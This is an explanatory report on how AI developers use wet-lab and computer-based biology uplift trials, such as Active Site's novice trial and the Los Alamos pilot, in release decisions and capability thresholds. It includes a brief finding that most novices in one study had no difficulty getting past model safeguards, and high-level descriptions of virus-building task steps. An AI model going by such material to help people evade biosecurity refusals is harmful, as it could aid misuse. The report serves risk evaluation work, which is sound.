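# Wet-lab uplift trials in AI release decisions: how to use their results and how often to repeat them

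## What a wet-lab uplift trial measures and why release decisions came to need one

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with access to an AI model than people who have only other resources, such as the internet. In biology, the worry is that a chatbot could supply the expertise an untrained person would need to make a dangerous pathogen. Researchers cannot test this directly because building parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. They instead use safer stand-in tasks that require similar skills.

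A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle liquids, cells and other biological material. In a wet-lab uplift trial, participants work in such a lab, some with an AI model and some without, and researchers score what the participants produce.

Before each launch, the companies that build the most capable models have to judge how much help with biology a new model could give and what protections it needs. For some years they could rely on computer-based question-and-answer tests. In 2025 models began to outscore human experts on those tests, and the scores were no longer enough to make that judgment.

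### How a trial is built

An uplift trial has the same basic design as a drug trial. Researchers recruit people of a defined kind, often novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. The AI arm may use one or more models, while the control arm has the internet but no AI model. Both arms do the same tasks under the same time limit, and researchers measure the same outcome in each. Random assignment matters because people who choose to work with a chatbot may differ in skill or patience from people who don't. If participants chose their own group, the comparison would mix those differences with the effect of the model.

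The control arm gives the baseline. A novice who finishes a task with a model's help might have finished it with a search engine, so the success count from the AI arm alone doesn't measure uplift. If 10% of the control arm and 25% of the AI arm finish, uplift is 15 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.5. These two figures can leave very different impressions when the baseline is low. For example, a rise from 1% to 4% is a fourfold increase but a gain of only 3 percentage points.

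Trial designers also choose whether to give the AI arm a model with safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse of a released model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. A trial without safeguards measures how much the model can help people, while a trial with them measures how much the released product would help. Both results depend on elicitation, which means getting the best help a model can give through prompting, tools and practice. Participants who use a model badly will show little uplift even if it could have helped them a lot.

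### Benchmarks, written plans and laboratory work

Most tests of dangerous biological capability are in silico, meaning they are done on a computer or on paper. The most common is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers by itself. A developer can run one in hours on every new model and compare the scores. The only people who take part are the experts who set the reference score, so a benchmark measures what the model knows, and developers have to infer uplift from the result.

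A graded written plan comes closer. People with and without a model draft a plan or a laboratory protocol, and specialists mark it against a rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one such trial that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, the AI group also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In groups that small, one or two unusually able participants can shift the average considerably. The institute listed no human uplift trial of any kind for the six other developers it reviewed, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

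A plan can also score well and still fail. In a later Anthropic trial on virology protocols, mean scores ranged from 0.27 in the control arm to 0.68 in the arm labelled agentic Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model). Participants who worked with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures each. Hindustan Times reported Anthropic's finding that PhD-level scientists with its models wrote better protocols than those with only the internet, but that every one of the protocols contained an error that would have made a real experiment fail.

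In a wet-lab trial, participants carry out the plan, so graders don't have to guess whether it would succeed. The trial also tests skills that a written plan leaves out, such as handling, timing, noticing that something looks wrong and working out why. A laboratory study is an uplift trial only if it measures how much further people get with the model than without it. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a standard cloning procedure 79-fold, which shows how well the model's ideas worked at the bench but doesn't measure that difference.

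### A release decision in outline

When a developer has finished or nearly finished training a model, its staff and some outside testers check the model for dangerous capabilities. The developer compares the results with the capability thresholds in its safety framework, which are the levels of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. It then chooses the safeguards and launches the model.

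Besides deciding whether to release a model, a developer can release versions of it with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI did something similar in October 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights (the learned parameters) as its flagship GPT-6 Astra. Rosalind refuses fewer questions, and only organisations that OpenAI has approved can use it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

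Developers typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned launch, as Luca Righetti wrote in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. In that time it ran its benchmarks and a set of multi-step computer tasks, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours talking with the models. A week is long enough for that sort of work but too short for a group of novices to complete a laboratory course.

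### Why benchmark scores used to be enough

Righetti writes that models used to do worse than experts on biology benchmarks, and that companies could use this to help rule out risk. A model that gives worse troubleshooting advice than a working scientist is unlikely to be able to stand in for one. This argument was never conclusive, because a model's answer to a single question can understate what a patient user could get from it over many hours. But it was quick to make, and low scores clearly suggested low risk.

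SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, some with images. Each question presents a laboratory scenario and four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took parts of the test averaged 22.1%. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

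A low score could clear a model, but a high score did not support an equally firm conclusion. The model might turn novices into competent laboratory workers, or novices might misread, misapply or never think to ask for its good advice. Developers responded by assuming the worse case. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. OpenAI took the same approach to a product it launched that year. Its *ChatGPT agent* treats the system as High capability in biology while saying that the company lacks "definitive evidence" of meaningful help.

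VCT scores have risen since then. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 54% for the next flagship, which also beat every human expert on each of four knowledge benchmarks. SecureBio measured 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, excluding questions the model refused to answer.

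OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a developer uses such numbers. OpenAI ran four tests that bear on its High threshold, which concerns giving novices meaningful help with known threats, and compared each score with an indicative threshold based on expert performance. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculated a cautious upper bound by counting every refusal as a success.

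| Test | Questions | Expert-based threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (SecureBio's questions) | 322, select all true statements | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published protocols) | 108, short answer | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
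| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 156, short answer | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

With refusals counted as successes, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. The company thinks the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, or close to it, and is considering retiring both. A saturated test no longer separates one strong model from another. The virology test still does, since scores are in the fifties and have room to rise, but it can no longer clear new flagship models because they all score far above the expert line.

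The third row of the table shows another weakness. On that test GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as Astra, scored 78.3% against Astra's 63.3%, as Infobae reported. Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%, so much of the gap reflects refusals rather than knowledge. Small differences in set-up also affect scores. On 30 October OpenAI corrected Astra's score on another SecureBio benchmark, World Class Bio, from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the original run had web search enabled and the comparison models' runs did not.

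OpenAI describes its High classification of Astra as precautionary and says further wet-lab uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It hypothesizes that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for novices, but none of its four tests has novices do laboratory work. If models give novices little real help, the safeguards hinder legitimate biologists for little benefit. If models help novices a great deal, safeguards that a developer chose by guessing may be too weak.

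### What models do for novices at a computer

One large study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used benchmarks to test people rather than models alone. It gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The control arm could search the web with AI features turned off. The AI arm could use a range of leading models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

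The participants formed two cohorts with different study designs. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between working with and without models so that each served as their own comparison. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, did the coding and multi-step tasks, and the researchers placed each of them in only one arm.

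Accuracy was about 5% for controls and over 17% for novices with models, roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in the two arms. The AI arm did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long virology design task for which the researchers had given everyone the key published paper, and they suspect that this left the models little to add.

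On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models also outscored experts on a test about human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but scored lower than experts on general molecular biology, 25.3% to 32.5%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which somewhat biases the comparison in the novices' favor. The VCT comparison also includes only ten people, though each answered many questions.

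The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone reached 49.2%, nearly double the score of novices with models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to poor elicitation. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, about half reported uncertainty when different models gave different answers, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. However, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models (27.8%) outscored the best model alone (21.1%). A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to what a person will achieve with it, and the size of the gap depends on the task and the user.

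Of the participants with access to models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This result is uncomfortable for developers who rely on refusals, though it doesn't show that participants got everything they asked for.

The study establishes that models from early 2025 gave novices substantial uplift on computer-based biology, which is all it was designed to test. Scale AI, the company that led the work with SecureBio, notes that in a laboratory any knowledge would still have to be turned into action, and Zhang and colleagues call the step to the wet lab an urgent open question. There is reason to expect some of the uplift to be lost in that step. A person who needs a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad, as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of cold-war weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times. Trusting bad advice on a multiple-choice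 test leads to a wrong answer at most, but a wrong step at the bench can ruin weeks of work, and the novice may never learn which step it was.

### A slow test and a fast schedule

Only a laboratory trial can measure that loss, and such trials are rare. The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest so far in the summer of 2025, with 153 novices. It found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed the core tasks from end to end, which surprised many experts. The trial cost $1.9 million and took eight weeks in the laboratory, and a team of four had worked on it for more than a year. Righetti noted in his essay for METR that four new frontier models came out while it ran.

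Releases have not slowed since. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, and Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. A wet-lab trial that began on November 9 would have been in its second week when Gemini 4 Neon appeared. Developers therefore have to decide how to use a test that takes months and costs millions when the models they need to evaluate change every few weeks.

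## What the wet-lab trials so far did and found

Active Site's trial is the only published wet-lab uplift trial with more than ten participants, and it supplies most of the evidence on whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Two earlier pilots had ten and eight participants, too few to measure an effect. No trial has shown that access to a model makes novices more likely to finish a complex piece of laboratory work. But so few participants in Active Site's trial finished the work that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

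### How Active Site set up its trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mid-2025 models would help novices with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

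About four in five participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. The 127 who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. The participants were new to laboratory work, but they probably learned faster than most people would.

The participants attempted five tasks. The warm-up was micropipetting (handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately). The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The last task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Together the tasks model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers used an adeno-associated virus, which doesn't cause disease and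 cannot replicate by itself. It is also generally simpler to build than influenza, according to Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out which equipment they needed and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff supervised safety but gave no technical help. The trial was easier than real life in two respects: participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

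Participants in both arms could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read forums but not post on them. The 77 people in the AI arm could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the end. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the results apply to the models themselves rather than the released products. The researchers blocked AI tools for the 76 people in the control arm. Four of them reported using AI tools anyway, but excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions.

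An independent statistician assigned participants to the arms using a procedure that outsiders can audit. Participants necessarily knew which arm they were in, but the scientists who scored their work did not. Two coordinators who did no scoring collected the samples, and staff then assessed samples from both arms in mixed batches.

Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, and they finished the analysis plan and code before they learned who had been in which arm. These precautions mattered because the researchers later changed some of the rules. On the second day, they added an easier pass mark for the warm-up so that more people could move on to the other tasks. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach it. They still didn't know the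 results by arm, so they could not have picked a mark that favored one arm.

An institutional review board and a biosafety committee approved the work. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorized it. The money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, from Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, and from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, but no funder had authority over the design. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models were being tested, also helped with design and operations, which makes the blinding and advance registration more valuable.

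### Nine people finished the core tasks

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 controls (6.6%) achieved. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

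Active Site points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 and the headline result would have favored the models.

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
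| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% in the AI arm against 55.3% in the arm without AI (P = 0.059). If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favor would occur about 6% of the time.

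Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider and statistically significant, with 79.7% of the AI arm succeeding against 62.5% of controls (P = 0.025). This result needs caution because people who stay to the end of a study may differ from those who leave, so analyzing only the stayers loses some of the protection that random assignment gives. Hong and colleagues also compared the arms on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one difference will look significant by luck. The timing also favored the AI arm, however. Its members succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts, against four for controls.

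### Almost everyone expected more

The researchers had planned for many more successes. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people per arm would have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12.0% of controls and 27.0% of the AI arm to succeed, or about nine and 21 people in a trial of this size.

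The forecasters were clearly wrong about the gain in percentage points. They expected 15, but the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. However, they also expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and that ratio is still inside the interval for the risk ratio because the baseline was so low.

Most of the error came from two tasks, molecular cloning and virus production. The planners assumed that 58.5% of controls would manage molecular cloning, but only 18% did. They assumed that 85.5% of participants with models would manage it, but only 16% did. Virus production also went far worse than planned in both arms. Their assumption for controls in cell culture, 53%, was very close to the actual rate.

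So few controls succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They think longer trials or larger pilots may be necessary to avoid the same problem. How a developer should interpret a null result from such a trial depends on how large an effect would have changed its decision.

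### The pooled estimate and the 22 steps

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable each size of effect is. The model uses the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others, and it accounts for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that access to AI helps at all is 85.5%. For completing the three core tasks, the estimated risk ratio is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

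The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI arm was ahead on 21, all but the final step of molecular cloning. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17, with the same exception.

These analyses suggest a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than the main outcome. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, when they could have combined the data in many ways. It also includes the warm-up, at which about four in five people in each arm succeeded, and RNA measurement, which isn't necessary for producing a virus. To produce a virus, a novice has to succeed at every core task, including cloning, where the AI arm did slightly worse.

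The lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps within a task depend on one another. Everyone who reaches the fourth step has already passed the first three, so an early lead tends to persist on later steps. The same people also did all four tasks. The result is therefore much closer to four related comparisons than to 22 separate ones. Some early steps also require very little, such as reporting that they had started the task or requesting materials, even the wrong ones.

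The researchers had preregistered one intermediate milestone for each task, which gives a fairer test of partial progress. On RNA measurement, 18.2% of the AI arm reached the milestone, against 9.2% of controls. The AI arm was also ahead on cell culture and cloning. Ten people in each arm reached the virus production milestone. None of the four differences was statistically significant.

The extra analyses are still useful because they draw on the work of everyone in the trial, and nine finishers are too few to show much. These analyses make a small benefit more likely than none. Hong and colleagues also use the pooled estimate to argue that AI models probably didn't multiply success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. That limit depends on the statistical model and on treating the tasks as similar, and it applies to the average novice using the AI models of mid-2025.

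### How participants used the models

Before the researchers assigned participants to arms, they gave everyone four hours of training in how to use AI models. It covered prompting, working with images and documents, and dealing with made-up answers, but used no examples from the trial's tasks. People in the AI arm then sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Their use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process).

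About 40% never uploaded an image, although sending a photo is often the quickest way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the researchers could count uploads only on OpenAI's and Google's platforms.

Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach skills such as sterile technique better than text can. Between the second and eighth weeks, controls became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people who had models became less convinced that the models had helped. The two arms reported similar effort and frustration, so the people with models probably didn't lose confidence in them just because the tasks were hard.

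Participants who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. This is weak evidence that heavy use doesn't help. A fixed increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a considerable benefit is still possible. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit.

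The small effect could mean that the models weren't good enough, or that novices didn't get the best out of them. The molecular cloning records suggest that the models were at least partly responsible. This task required participants to analyse DNA sequences and select the right materials, and the models often got both wrong. People in the AI arm submitted their first request for materials sooner than controls, but they requested the correct materials at a similar rate. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, described a related weakness in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The models it tested could retrieve DNA sequences from databases but struggled to complete a whole design.

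A commentary, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), compares the trial with the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices with models did far better than controls. It concludes that the cognitive obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The laboratory results only partly fit this conclusion. The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, which depends heavily on handling and on judging the health of cells by eye. In cloning, where much of the difficulty was working out what to make and what to use, models gave no visible advantage in final success. The models of mid-2025 still made reasoning mistakes, and novices still had to manage the handling themselves.

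### The earlier pilots

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no wet-lab experience. The three-day task was to get common laboratory bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each person could make two attempts.

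On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favor about one time in four. By the end of the second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. A laboratory test confirmed the intended product for three people with o1 and two without. On either of these last two measures, a different result for one person could have erased the difference.

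Experts also stepped in when participants were stuck, which makes the results a poor guide to what people can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues say their results are consistent with uplift but that the study was too small for statistical significance. The Los Alamos National Laboratory is more confident and says the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills.

The pilot was more informative about what goes wrong when a person uses a model's help to operate a machine. In early runs, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see, listen and talk. Volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A novice might spend some time looking for a button that someone with experience would know at once didn't exist. Written answers from o1 largely solved that problem, but volunteers complained that the answers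 were too long and slowed the work down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should abandon statistical significance and focus on recording where people succeed and fail. They think people differ too much in ability and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. A detailed record can help a developer choose safeguards. For example, if novices depend on a model to operate a particular kind of equipment, the developer could have the model refuse such requests. But to make a decision about a capability threshold, the developer needs to know how large the uplift is, which a list of mistakes doesn't show. Active Site's trial collected both kinds of evidence, at a much larger scale.

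Anthropic ran its own pilot in 2024, in which eight participants attempted basic laboratory procedures. It saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet (Anthropic, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). When most controls succeed, a model has little room to improve on them. Anthropic took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words, may be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. It then co-sponsored the larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

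The larger trial supports that hint for cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the controls managed it without one. The trial doesn't support the hint for cloning or virus production, where fewer than one in five controls succeeded.

The trials also show how hard it is to choose a task of the right difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that their task was so easy that it didn't separate the two groups well, and they recommend tasks that very few controls can complete. Active Site's core sequence was that hard, but almost nobody in either group completed it. To detect uplift, a trial needs a task that most people fail without a model but a fair number could pass with one, and researchers can only guess in advance which tasks those are.

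### What the UK institute has published

The UK AI Security Institute also studies how using models affects success in laboratory tasks, but it has published little of that work. In its best-known result in this area, non-experts who used models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute graded the protocols against a rubric and had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check the rubric. This laboratory work didn't test whether the novices could carry out what they had written.

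Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities when it says AI made people almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol. If 30% of the control group had written a feasible protocol, for instance, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 67% in the other group, a little over twice the share.

Transformer also quotes the institute as saying that its internal studies found "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a model. This may matter more than the result on written protocols because it concerns work at the bench. But the institute hasn't published the number of participants, the tasks or the success rate of a control arm, so the statement doesn't measure uplift. The comparison with a control arm matters because Active Site's controls also succeeded at cell culture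 more often than not.

### No results yet for 2026 models or trained biologists

No one has published results from a wet-lab uplift trial of a 2026 model. The newest models in any published trial are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, and participants in Active Site's trial had access to them only in its last weeks. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still describes the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

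Active Site says it is committed to repeating and refining its trial. It says it could extend the method to people with more training, such as PhD students, and to other skills, such as chemical synthesis. It also mentions biological design tools, specialised AI models for designing things such as proteins. It gave no dates for any of this.

Trials with experienced participants could give quite different results. Hong and colleagues note that people with a background in biology can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers, both of which novices found hard. They might therefore gain more from the same model. But a trained biologist may already be able to do the task, which leaves less for the model to add. No published wet-lab trial has measured which effect is larger.

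Such a trial would also be harder to run. Trained biologists may differ by years of practice in the technique the task requires, so they are less alike than novices with less than two weeks of experience. Random assignment evens out such differences in large groups, but experienced people are expensive to recruit, so the groups would probably be small. Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing people with similar training, or by testing their skills beforehand and splitting matched pairs between the arms.

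Another untested case is a novice who designs an experiment with a model's help and has someone else carry it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* raises the possibility of sending the work to trained staff or to a cloud laboratory, a commercial facility where machines carry out experiments to order. The novice's poor bench skills would then hardly matter, and the quality of the design would matter much more. Active Site's participants had to do all the lab work themselves, so their results give little indication of how far such a novice would get.

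## Fixing in advance what result would matter, and reading the result against it

A wet-lab trial produces two success rates and a range of plausible values for the gap between them. The developer has to compare that gap with a capability threshold, but Anthropic and OpenAI write their biological thresholds in words, so someone has to decide how much uplift the words describe. That amount is the decision margin, which is fixed before the trial and is the size of uplift that would change the release decision or the safeguards. Whether Active Site's result clears the models in its trial depends almost entirely on which margin is chosen.

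### How developers word the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons.

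Footnotes make CB-2 more precise. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The users are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The specialists they would otherwise have to recruit number in the hundreds. The comparison is with a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what tools available in 2021 could give them, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of engineering a threat by itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

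OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, repeats the two definitions as tiers 2 and 3. The wording may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was coming (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). However, OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels when it released GPT-Rosalind-6 at the end of October.

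Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called critical capability levels, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google DeepMind (2025, updated April 2026) says it applies safety measures before a model reaches one of these levels, and it has added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. A company that acts before a model reaches a threshold needs to know how close the model is to it, so even a modest uplift could affect its decisions.

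| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain known weapons, and deploy them | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy novel weapons without a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known threats | Tools of 2021 |
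| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a novel threat, or complete the engineering without people | None |

These definitions affect who should take part in a trial and what the control arm should have. Active Site's control arm, which had the internet but no AI, is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, though the internet of 2025 has more tutorials and videos, which probably helped the controls a little. A trial for CB-2 would have to give its control arm the AI models of 2023. Active Site's participants don't quite match the lower thresholds. Hong and colleagues report that 84% of them scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience, and many people with a "basic relevant technical background" have more experience than that.

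### Why "significantly" needs a number

Both companies use numbers elsewhere in their frameworks. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling in the rate of progress. For biological uplift, however, they use the words "significantly" and "meaningful" instead of numbers. OpenAI says its tier system for these weapons "quantifies" capability, but it defines tier 2 by examples, such as advice that resembles a conversation with a subject expert and leads to successful troubleshooting.

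If five in a hundred people succeed without a model and eight in a hundred succeed with one, the model has helped. The trial result alone cannot show whether it has helped "significantly", because that depends on what the person judging means by the word. Hong and colleagues say that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. Anthropic (2026) similarly acknowledges in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes CB-1.

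OpenAI already fixes in advance what score would matter on its computer-based tests. On the tacit-knowledge test, the indicative score is 80%, and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% once OpenAI counted refusals as correct, Infobae reported. A decision margin would serve the same purpose for a laboratory trial, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets one for its biological thresholds.

Anthropic leaves numbers out because, it says, it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong overall argument for safety instead. Its own history partly supports this view. An early version of its policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to ensure that tests would catch a dangerous capability before a model had grown too far beyond it. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy log that the evaluations in one domain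 were never designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence.

That is a good argument against writing a permanent number into a company's policy, but a weaker one against setting a margin in the plan for one trial, because by then the designers know the tasks, the participants and the pass marks. Anthropic also concedes that, with this flexibility, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Without a margin, a company that wants to launch could correctly say that the AI arm in Active Site's trial did slightly worse than the controls, and a critic could correctly answer that the data are compatible with a doubling.

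### Choosing the margin

The only available figure is an illustration from Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, and he didn't propose it as a limit. In his essay for METR, he says that if a future trial found a larger uplift, "say, 15 percentage points", people would now be better able to interpret it because the first trial established how well novices do unaided. He urges companies to think in advance about which results would trigger safeguards. He also separates when to start building safeguards from when they must work reliably, which suggests that a developer could use two margins, with the lower one for starting the work.

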